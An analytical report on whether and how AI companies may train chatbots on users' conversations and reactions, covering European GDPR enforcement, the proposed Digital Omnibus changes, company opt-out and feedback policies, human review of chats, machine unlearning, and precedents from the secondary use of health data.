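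In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a German consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. After a preliminary examination, the court found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

Meta had already changed its plans by then. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had persuaded Meta to pause in June 2024. When Meta resumed almost a year later, it had added clearer notices, a better way to object, and measures to de-identify data and filter the model's output. The ruling is useful to developers, but it concerned things people had posted for others to read. Both the EDPB and the CNIL treat such posting as a reason to expect further use, and that reason doesn't apply to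 private chats.

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in a case about ChatGPT, partly because the company had trained its models without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the authority had no power to decide the case.

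Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The court held that the Italian authority should have handed over the whole case at that point, including the part about earlier conduct. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, a question ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take up.

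This was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period of ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Regulators have had more success without fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. In August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts, and X agreed to end the practice permanently.

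The Data Protection Commission (DPC) now prefers to intervene before a product launches. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss new products with the regulator and change the design early. This is probably quicker than a lawsuit, but companies can alter their plans without anyone publishing the legal reasoning, so other developers and users learn the outcome but not where the legal limit is. Newman (2026) reports in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* that a DPC commissioner said in April 2026 that the regulator can review whether AI companies apply the balancing test correctly.

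### How far the Irish statement on private messages reaches

The clearest limit so far is in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). It covers AI agents that users connect to their email or direct messages. Several unnamed companies had planned to train their models on data the agents extracted from these messages. The DPC told them that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and does not comply with the GDPR, and the companies committed not to do it.

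The statement does not mention what people type to a chatbot. Whether its reasoning also applies to that text depends on which of the DPC's concerns matters most.

One concern is how private the material is, which applies fully to the panic-attack chat, since few emails are as intimate. Another is that someone who emails a friend doesn't know the friend's agent will read the message and never had a chance to refuse. A chatbot conversation normally has no such person in it, because the woman is writing to the company's own product and can look up its settings. But when users write about other people, as with Tom's diagnosis, or paste in a message from somebody else, those people have no chance to refuse either.

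In the statement, the DPC also reminds people of their right to opt out of AI training and advises them to read companies' policies. That would be strange advice if the DPC believed that all training on users' data needed consent. The better reading is that it has ruled out one source of data and left ordinary chats to the usual tests. On that reading, what a user confides to a chatbot weighs heavily in the balancing test but does not make the training unlawful in every case.

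Reactions to an agent can fall on both sides of this line. Suppose the woman connects her email account and asks for a summary of a letter from her clinic. She then types, "You left out the appointment, as usual." She wrote the complaint to the agent, but a model can learn from it only together with the summary, which repeats what the letter says. Training on that exchange would mean using a private communication, so the company should leave the exchange out. It could still count how often users complain about missing appointments.

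The DPC separately told the companies that they may not train on special category data, such as health data, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several committed not to use it. Talks on this and other issues are continuing.

### What the proposed change to the GDPR would settle

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital rules. The AI Act part is already in force, but the part on data is still under negotiation. Article 88c in the data part would name legitimate interests, which developers prefer, as a legal basis for processing personal data to develop and operate AI systems.

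Member states at first explicitly rejected Article 88c in their April 2026 draft, as Agence Europe (2026) reported, although the EDPB and EDPS had supported the idea if lawmakers added safeguards. By September, a leaked draft from the Irish presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, contained a new version called Article 88bis. Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become available to AI companies. ETUCE, Europe's federation of education unions, complained in its statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had dropped the Commission's exclusion for children and its protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object.

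The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises Article 88bis as allowing companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests under the existing Article 6(1)(f). The text also refers to safeguards and the right to object.

Commentators disagree about how much this would change. According to noyb, processing in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume that the company's interest prevails. Cornelißen concludes that the balancing test would still apply, since it is part of Article 6(1)(f), and this reading fits the reference to that provision better. ETUCE raises a more modest and more convincing concern that a special article for AI could lead regulators and courts to presume that training is valuable, and so to favour it in the balancing test before looking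 at the facts. noyb is right that people can already object to processing based on legitimate interests, so repeating that right among the safeguards adds little.

Reports also conflict on Germany's vote. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the Council's position, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Rudl's account is more likely to be right because it names the three opponents and cites government sources for Germany's complaint that the Commission had not assessed the impact beforehand. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) also reports that Germany led the countries that asked for more time in June. The German objections that Rudl describes mostly concern cookies, so the government may have supported the article on AI while opposing the package.

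The Council's position is not law. The Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The Council and Parliament then have to negotiate a common text with the Commission, and any part of the Council's position could change.

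If Article 88bis became law as it stands, companies could in principle train on users' reactions without consent, and campaigners could no longer argue that AI training as such falls outside legitimate interests. That would remove most of the remaining doubt about the programmer's complaint. The article would not decide whether a company needs distressed people's reactions or whether those people could expect the training, because both questions are part of the legitimate interests test it refers to.

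The Council would also add a rule that pseudonymised data is not personal data for a third party that cannot identify anyone from it. This largely follows the CJEU's 2025 judgment on the Spanish bank. The GDPR would still cover labelling contractors.

Health data would get a separate, narrower exception. As Cornelißen describes it, sensitive data may be in a training set only as a leftover that the company did not set out to collect. A company that finds such data must delete it. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

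This exception would help a developer that collects complaints about code and overlooks one user's remark about her migraine. It is less clear whether it would cover a general chatbot, because the developer expects some health details and could hardly call them a remnant if it had made no serious attempt to filter them out. The exception would not help a company that selects chats because the users sounded distressed. That company would be collecting accounts of illness deliberately and would still need explicit consent to train on them.

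## What opting out does and does not stop

A company that relies on legitimate interests can train on a user's reactions until she objects. Most chatbot companies let her object with a switch in the settings. The switch normally stops future training on ordinary chats, but the company can still use the same messages in other ways. One thumbs-down can also make a conversation available for training again.

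### The default settings

King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford read 28 policy documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. A developer's main privacy policy often left out important details, and the researchers had to consult six documents for OpenAI alone.

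OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) likewise excludes commercial services. King and colleagues call this difference between business and consumer users a two-tiered system. Paying for an individual plan doesn't give someone the business protections, because OpenAI also turns training on for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

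The table combines the companies' own pages with King and colleagues' findings. Entries marked with an asterisk date from May 2025.

| Company | Training on consumer chats | Retention | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On unless the user turns it off | In the history until deleted, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | A parent may manage the setting on a linked teen account |
| Anthropic | The user chooses, with the switch initially on for existing users in 2025 | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | No users under 18 |
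| Google | On unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off, up to 3 years for chats that staff review | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in* |
| Meta | On, with an objection form in the EU | As long as Meta needs the data* | Accepts users from 13 and mentions no special rule for their chats* |
| Microsoft | On unless the user turns it off* | Deletes chats periodically* | Does not train on signed-in users under 18* |

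Anthropic used to be the exception because its earlier *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on chats unless the user opted in, reported the material, or wrote something that the company flagged for safety review. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would ask all consumer users to decide whether their chats could be used for training. After 8 October, existing users could not continue using Claude until they chose. The change covered only new or resumed chats, so adding one line to an old conversation could bring it under the new rules.

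Outside Europe, Meta offers the least control. PolitiFact found no way for American users to opt out of training on their conversations with Meta AI. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on these conversations in the EU and provide a form for objecting. Meta excluded public posts by EU users under 18, but the announcement mentions no such exclusion for their chatbot messages. Meta's description of its training data says that labels may show "sentiment" or human ratings, but does not link them specifically to users' reactions.

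### One opt-out from start to finish

Suppose the woman with panic attacks has used a free ChatGPT account since January and decides in March that she doesn't want OpenAI to train on her chats. She opens the settings, selects "Data controls" and turns off "Improve the model for everyone". Her choice applies to the website and the mobile app. If she also uses ChatGPT without signing in, she has to change the setting separately in that browser. Voice mode has its own control.

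When a user opts out, OpenAI promises to keep only her new conversations out of training, so her earlier chats are less well protected. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a stronger opt-out, which keeps both old and new chats out of future training. Even with Anthropic's opt-out, her data stays in training runs that have already begun and in finished models.

She could also delete the January chats. OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from her account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. The first exception could matter a great deal, because a training team would want de-identified copies. The second has already affected users, because a court order in a lawsuit by The New York Times required OpenAI to retain consumer chats indefinitely. That obligation did not end until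 26 September 2025 (OpenAI, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, 2025).

Safety checks continue after an opt-out. OpenAI's staff and contractors may still read chats to investigate abuse, handle legal matters or fix problems. Anthropic may still use flagged conversations to train models for its safety team, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the scores its classifiers gave them for up to seven years.

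ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a page from a site that tracks such policies, criticises this exception because Anthropic alone decides which chats to flag. It is reasonable to stop a user planning a fraud from switching off fraud detection, but detecting a dangerous message and training on it are separate uses. The policy clause ConductAtlas quotes also covers advancing "AI safety research", which could include much more than training a fraud detector. Anthropic's help page doesn't explain whether a chat that triggers the helpline banner counts as flagged.

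Opting out does not stop product analytics either. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that a user's settings do not control whether Google processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. A company can therefore keep counting how often people complain about a type of reply, but whole conversations would count as anonymised only if they passed the EDPB's tests.

Opting out of training doesn't necessarily stop chats from being used for advertising either. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Facebook changed its privacy policy in December 2025 to cover prompts, replies and feedback given to Meta AI, and to allow their use for personalising content and ads.

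### A thumbs-down after opting out

Sending feedback overrides the opt-out at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If a user turns off training and later gives a reply a thumbs-down, OpenAI and Anthropic may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic does not combine that conversation with the user's other conversations.

If a user gives feedback while "Keep activity" is off, Google may collect the last 24 hours of their chats as context, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Specially trained staff review this material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Based on that wording, if a user gives a recipe a thumbs-down at noon, Google could also collect their conversation about panic attacks from the night before.

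Opting out protects an outburst more than it protects deliberate feedback. If a user who has opted out types "You're useless", the company must leave her words out of ordinary training, but if she presses the thumbs-down button, it may use those words and the conversation around them.

Companies have a fair argument for collecting some context with feedback, since nobody can learn much from a thumbs-down without seeing the reply. They can also point out that the user chose to send the feedback. But a user who has already opted out of training may think she is reporting only one bad answer. A company could respect both her opt-out and her choice to send feedback by collecting only the rated reply and the question before it, then asking whether it may add the rest of the conversation.

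### What Project Lily showed about informed choice

A user who leaves training on may also be letting people read her chats. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a September 2026 article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information.

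The contractors look for flaws such as condescension, excessive emojis and sycophancy, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Their guidelines also forbid the chatbot from claiming to have human experiences, for instance by telling someone "I know what that's like". One reviewer said the instructions change constantly and are often contradictory. Separate teams look for threats and signs of self-harm.

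Paid reviewers could correct one of the main faults in users' reactions, because they can mark down a flattering reply that the user loved or approve sensible advice that made her angry. But to do this, they have to read what she wrote.

OpenAI hides usernames from the contractors and tries to filter out personal information before they read the chats, though it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what she has used ChatGPT for and where she may live.

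The summary could undo much of the filtering, because a reviewer might read in one place which ward in Ghent a nurse works on and that she has panic attacks, even if she had mentioned these in separate chats.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer before publication, but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI's current help pages do disclose this, but it is easy to miss because the label on the switch, "Improve the model for everyone", doesn't mention human review. One person who worked with the prompts told 404 Media that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

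Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does, and Constantin reports that this applies to users who have the training setting on. Google warns users in its privacy notice not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information contractors see, but allows them some access in personalisation projects. King and colleagues describe reporting in which journalists identified at least one person from chats that Meta's contractors had reviewed. A user who thinks only software reads her messages can't make an informed choice about training, so the company should mention human readers beside the opt-out switch.

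### Removing one person from a trained model

An opt-out cannot easily reach a finished model because training mixes the effects of different examples. Each training step changes the model's parameters $\theta$ according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(d_t; \theta_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the example used at that step, $L$ measures the model's error on it, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The change depends on the example and on the current parameters, which already reflect every earlier example.

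In the earlier example, the woman's complaint lowered the reward model's score for "see a doctor" from 1 to 0.927 and raised the score for the comforting reply. If another user then makes the same complaint, the score for "see a doctor" falls to 0.857. If the woman now wants her influence removed, the company could add back the 0.073 that her complaint subtracted, which would give 0.930. But a model that had learned only from the other user would give "see a doctor" a score of 0.927. The results differ because the woman's complaint had already narrowed the gap between the two replies' scores, so the other user's complaint had slightly less effect.

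An error of 0.003 hardly matters, but a large model may have billions of parameters and go through many thousands of later training steps. A developer would also need a record of her contribution to subtract it. The reliable method is to retrain the model from a point before it was trained on her chat. If her reaction trained a reward model, the company would also have to retrain the chatbot that learned from its scores.

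*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes reducing the retraining needed for a deletion by dividing the training data among several smaller models and combining their answers. Only the model trained on the deleted data then has to be retrained. This could work for a set of small reward models, but it's a poor fit for a chatbot built as one very large model. Developers can also train a model to suppress particular information or filter its output. These methods may stop the model from repeating the woman's story without removing what it learned from her reaction.

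Removing user IDs protects the woman from people who work with the training data, but it also makes her chat harder to find if she later asks the company to delete it.

One person's reactions usually influence a chatbot so little that retraining it to remove them would be disproportionate, unless the model can reproduce something private about her. The CNIL's suggestion of a delay before training makes more sense, because it gives people time to change their minds. If a company released a new model every five hours, as Cursor has, someone who changed her mind the next morning would be too late.

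### The right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person can object at any time, on grounds relating to her particular situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It must also tell her about this right by the time it first communicates with her, and must do so clearly and separately from other information, so a sentence deep in a privacy policy would not be enough.

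Withdrawing consent is simpler. The user needs no reason, and the company cannot answer that its own interests are more important.

Google relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for typed Gemini chats, but it asks for consent before using audio and recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video mode, to improve its services. If a user says "You're useless" aloud, Google doesn't train on the recording unless the user has allowed it. But the transcript falls under "Keep activity", so Google may train on it until the user turns that setting off.

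In practice, using the companies' switches is easier than objecting under Article 21, because a user does not have to describe her situation. Meta has also promised to honour every objection form it receives. But if a company treats such a switch as its way of handling objections, the feedback exception becomes hard to justify. A general wish to improve the product is unlikely to count as compelling grounds after someone has refused. Without such grounds, the company would need her consent, which she does not give through an unexplained click.

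Objections also do little for people whom users write about. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a user's objection at Meta doesn't cover what other people post about her, for which Meta has a separate form. Tom, whose flatmate told a chatbot about his multiple sclerosis, would have to find out that she had done so before he could object.

### How defaults and layout change the answer

People often keep whatever setting a company has chosen. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about future ones. When participants had to tick a box to be contacted, about 48% ticked it, but when they had to tick a box to avoid contact, about 96% left it blank. The gap may be different for training on private chats, which is a much more serious matter than being contacted about surveys.

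The layout of a consent notice also affects how many people agree. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues showed different cookie notices to 40 participants during their ordinary browsing. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the study measured actual choices rather than hypothetical ones.

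Anthropic's 2025 notice had a large "Accept" button above smaller text about training, with the switch beside it already on, according to a press report that techyes reposted. Someone in a hurry could accept the new terms and allow training with one click. A switch that is already on works like a pre-ticked box, so in Europe the company would need a legal basis other than consent for people who left it on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the revised policy refers to legitimate interests.

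A company can also discourage refusal by withholding features from users who refuse. When a user turns off "Keep activity", Google disconnects Gemini from some services, including Google Workspace, and Gemini's feature for longer tasks stops working. Some of these features may need stored activity, but that would explain only why Google keeps the data, not why it trains on them. A user who wants Gemini to search her email can't allow storage but refuse training, because a single switch controls both.

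The companies' policy pages don't say how many people opt out. Even a very low number would be ambiguous, because the people who haven't opted out include both those who are happy to help and those who never saw the setting. Health services that reuse patients' records face the same problem. Whether silence can morally count as agreement is a separate question.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general federal right to opt out of AI training. The closest substitute is enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024 guidance, the FTC warned that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to use people's data for AI training and applies the change retroactively. Anthropic's 2025 change avoided the clearest version of this problem because the company notified users and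 did not apply the change to old chats unless users resumed them.

The FTC has gone further than European regulators on models that companies have already trained. Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, told users it would apply facial recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but for most users the feature was on by default and at first could not be turned off. The company also kept photos from deactivated accounts. In 2021, the FTC ordered it to delete those photos, the facial data it had derived without express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

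In 2023, the US government accused Amazon of indefinitely keeping children's voice recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, and of failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and delete certain data. The order also barred it from creating or improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. This remedy was weaker than the one in the Everalbum case because it didn't require Amazon to destroy Alexa's models.

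King and colleagues count three companies that the FTC had ordered to delete both data and algorithms, none of them a large chatbot developer. It is also much easier to order a company to destroy a small facial recognition model than a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people rely on. The threat of forced deletion is therefore most credible for narrow models, such as a reward model trained on chats that a company had promised not to use.

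Washington State gives stronger protection to health information. Under its My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in March 2024, a business needs consent to collect or use consumer health data unless doing so is necessary to provide a product or service the person requested. The law covers mental health data and health information that a company infers from other data. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and people can sue over violations.

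Answering the woman's message about panic attacks would be part of the service she asked for, but training on her reaction to the answer would probably need separate consent. The law exempts de-identified chats if they cannot reasonably be linked to a person and the company makes certain commitments. However, the details in a long conversation could still link it to her, which could also be a problem under the GDPR.

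In January 2026, Anthropic added a health data policy for users in states with such laws. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, it applies to people who connect outside health apps to Claude. The Washington law does not depend on that connection, so someone who types a diagnosis into a chat has also disclosed health data.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed a broader consent rule in December 2025. Its draft measures applied to human-like AI services, which imitate a person's character and engage users emotionally. Providers would have needed separate consent to train on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information, unless another law allowed it. The draft covered interaction data even when it was not sensitive, so a provider would have needed consent to train on "You're useless, you sound like everyone else" whether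 or not the sentence revealed anything about the user's health. This was only a draft for one kind of service, so it does not show what the final measures require or how they treat ordinary assistants.

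## Lessons from the secondary use of health data

A patient tells her doctor about panic attacks because she wants treatment. Years later, a researcher may want her record to study which treatments work, or a company may want it to build software. This is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Training on the woman's chat is similar, because she too was looking for help. Health services have argued about such reuse for decades and have recorded how many patients agree to it when asked.

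### Broad and dynamic consent

Researchers seldom know at the time of treatment what they will want to study later. If they need consent for each study, they have to keep going back to the same patients. In *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023) warn that these repeated requests may cause consent fatigue, in which people spend less time trying to understand each request or become less willing to agree. They describe an alternative, broad consent, in which a patient agrees once to many possible future projects within a certain scope.

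People who give broad consent may not foresee how their data will be used. In February 2026, the British government ordered NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS) in England, to pass general practitioners' (GPs') records to approved studies whose participants had explicitly agreed. In Pulse's *GP patient data to be made available for research*, David Wrigley of the British Medical Association pointed out that volunteers for UK Biobank, a large health study, had consented twenty years earlier. He wanted the NHS to notify patients and explain what happens if they change their minds.

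Dynamic consent lets people track how their data is used through a website or app and change their choices over time. De Man and colleagues consider it promising, but none of the 15 studies they reviewed had used it, so they could not tell whether it changes how many people consent.

A chatbot company could offer dynamic consent more easily than a hospital, because its users already log in. Like broad consent, the usual training switch sets few limits on later projects. With dynamic consent, the company could ask the woman, some days after her panic attack, whether it may train on that one conversation, and ask again if it wanted to use the conversation for a different kind of model.

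### Two attempts to collect England's GP records

GP records are unusually personal. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* notes that a GP may know a patient for decades and treat several generations of a family. The care.data programme would have copied these records to a national body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, for purposes that included research, planning and economic growth.

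The NHS did not ask patients for consent to its care.data programme. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, it planned to use anonymised data by default and to seek an advisory group's approval where that was impossible. It sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, but they did not mention care.data. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* reports that a BBC poll found less than a third of households had received one. Patients and doctors objected, and the NHS suspended the programme in February 2014, within weeks of its launch, and closed it in 2016.

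The care.data programme had a basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012, so illegality alone does not explain its failure. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) argues that it lacked a "social licence" because it did not meet public expectations that go beyond formal rules. Earlier research found that people cooperate with studies if they believe that taking part is voluntary, that nobody is exploiting them and that the work serves the public good. A chatbot company could pass the compatibility test and still fail in the same way.

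The government tried again on 12 May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a plan for a central database of pseudonymised GP records. Since 2018, patients had had a national opt-out, which stops most uses of their confidential records for research and planning, and campaigners urged people to use it. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs between the end of May and the end of June 2021. The share of registered patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%.

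NHS Digital put its General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) programme on hold indefinitely, according to ITPro's *NHS Digital delays patient data-sharing plans as millions opt-out*. The programme later lost 75% of its budget in one year, according to HSJ's *All General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) articles*. In February 2026, NHS Digital's *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)* page still described the collection as under development.

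Most of the people who opted out seem to have stayed out. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* page lists 3,619,104 opt-outs in November 2024, or 5.40% of registered patients. Because the opt-out covers most research and planning, people who objected to one database also withdrew their records from unrelated studies. A chatbot with a single opt-out setting for training has the same weakness, because a user who only wants to stop contractors from reading about her panic attacks must also withhold her complaints about broken code.

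Researchers and campaigners disagree about how much damage the opt-outs did. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of a rare cancer in 10 million adults, with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. The chance falls to 78% if a random 5% opt out, and to 71% if a random 20% do. Non-random opt-outs could do more harm, because they might create a false link between two illnesses or hide a real one. The campaign group medConfidential replies in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that the best evidence shows no material effect.

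At the present national opt-out rate, most large studies probably lose little data. The loss could matter more locally, since the rate in June 2021 ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Researchers cannot properly determine whether opt-outs bias their results, because they cannot examine the records of people who have opted out.

People who opt out may still support research. In a survey described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 42% of people who said they had opted out supported using patient data to improve digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. These figures need caution because many respondents seem to have misunderstood their own opt-out status. Among people comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out, far above the official rate.

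The 2026 research service handles conflicting choices more carefully than chatbot companies do. According to NHS England's *GP data for consented research service*, a patient's explicit consent to a particular study overrides an earlier national opt-out for that study, but it does not override a request to her GP practice not to release her record at all. By contrast, a chatbot user who has opted out of training can, by giving a thumbs-down, release a whole chat for training without having agreed to any particular project.

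Health opt-outs can also leave older data in use. *Medical Records* (Ahmed, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that a major GP research database receives no new data about patients who opt out. The answer does not mention removing data the database already held.

### Product testing as patient care at the Royal Free

In July 2015, doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust asked DeepMind, Google's AI company, to develop software using patient data. The result was Streams, a phone app for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* reports that data transfers began on 18 November 2015. DeepMind announced the work on 24 February 2016 without mentioning that it involved millions of identifiable records.

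*The Ethical Digital Surgeon* reports that the transfer covered the complete health records of 1.6 million patients over more than five years. Neither organisation had obtained the required approvals, including those from the Health Research Authority and the Confidentiality Advisory Group.

The hospital treated the transfer as direct care. Doctors normally need no separate consent to share a record with colleagues who are treating the patient, because patients expect it. Streams did support direct care once it was in use. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* describes how it analysed blood tests as they arrived and alerted specialists to possible kidney injuries. But testing unfinished software on old records does not treat the patients whose records are used, even if the finished app later saves lives.

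In 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found several shortcomings in the handling of the data and ordered an independent audit. The audit concluded that the hospital and DeepMind had not acted unlawfully. But patients who learned about the transfer only after it had begun had no chance to refuse.

DeepMind said that Streams did not use AI, so the case did not involve training a model on patients' records. But chatbot companies face the same temptation to describe development as part of the service. For example, a company might use the word "safety" to cover both showing the woman a helpline and keeping her message to train a better crisis detector.

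### Crisis conversations and customer service

Crisis Text Line, an American charity, lets people in distress text trained volunteers. It shared anonymised data from these conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had helped create and partly owned. Loris used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in a chat, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Of the four cases, this is the closest to training a chatbot on emotional reactions.

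Politico reported on the arrangement in late January 2022. On 31 January, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had stopped sharing data and had asked Loris to delete the data it had received. The charity said Loris had not accessed any data since the start of 2020. A founding board member wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data.

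Crisis Text Line had shown people a link to its terms when they first asked for help. The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line responds to scrutiny over sharing data* reports that those terms ran to 50 paragraphs. Someone who needs to talk to a counsellor immediately is in no position to read them or refuse. The charity afterwards put a short summary above the terms and promised to test better ways of obtaining consent without making it harder to reach a counsellor.

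Crisis Text Line had also defended itself by quoting the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had once called it a model steward of personal data. EPIC objected that this praise came from a discussion about sharing data with academics, not a technical review, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). EPIC also argued that using private crisis messages for commercial research is unethical no matter how thoroughly the messages are anonymized.

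The charity's plan had some merit, since customer service agents who notice distress may treat people better. Trujillo (2025), writing for Crisis Text Line, says the charity hoped to spread its methods for calming people down and perhaps earn money for its non-profit work, though it made no financial gain. But anonymisation only protects people from being identified, and the complaint was that a message to a counsellor had become material for a sales product. A chatbot company that used the woman's chat to improve its own replies about panic attacks would stay closer to her purpose than Loris did. If the company licensed a frustration detector built from such chats to call centres, its use of them would be little different from Loris's.

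### The European Health Data Space

*A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* distinguishes three legal approaches to secondary use: permitting it regardless of patients' wishes, permitting it unless they object, and requiring their consent. The cancer registry in the German state of Saxony is an example of the first approach. Doctors must report diagnosed cases, and a patient's objection restricts only the use of directly identifiable data.

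The European Union (2025) chose the second approach for its European Health Data Space, created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327. Hospitals, registries and other "health data holders" will have to make data available for approved projects. Patients can opt out, but most of the protection comes from public authorities that decide who may use the data and how.

Suppose a start-up wants to use hospital records to train a model that helps doctors recognise panic disorder. It would go through these steps:

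1. It applies to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must designate. It names the people who would see the data and explains the intended use, the expected benefit and the safeguards.
2. The authority checks that the purpose is on the permitted list and that the data are necessary. It provides anonymised data if these are enough, and otherwise pseudonymised data. It normally has three months to decide, with a possible extension of three more.
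3. If the authority grants a permit, the start-up works in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what each user does. The staff can analyse personal data there but can download only non-personal data.
4. The start-up publishes its results within 18 months of finishing. A permit lasts up to ten years and the authority can extend it once, by up to ten more.

Under the third step, a trained model that can reproduce a patient's details would probably count as personal data, so the start-up could not take it out of the secure environment.

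The permitted purposes are public health, policymaking, official statistics, education, scientific research and the improvement of care. Only public bodies may use data for the first three. Research explicitly includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, but the work must relate to health or care and aim to benefit people such as patients and doctors. It must also either contribute to public health or health technology assessment, or ensure high standards in care, medicines or medical devices. A project to test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about panic attacks might qualify, but a project to make a general chatbot more likeable would not.

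The regulation prohibits using the data for advertising, to make decisions that harm people, or to offer them worse terms in jobs, insurance or credit. It also prohibits using the data to develop harmful products, including services designed to create addiction. A company that breaks these rules or tries to identify patients can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

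These prohibitions would stop an insurer from obtaining patients' records to build a tool for rejecting applicants. But they concern the use of health data obtained through a permit, so they may not fully close the loophole that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe, in which someone later sells an anonymous model to an insurer.

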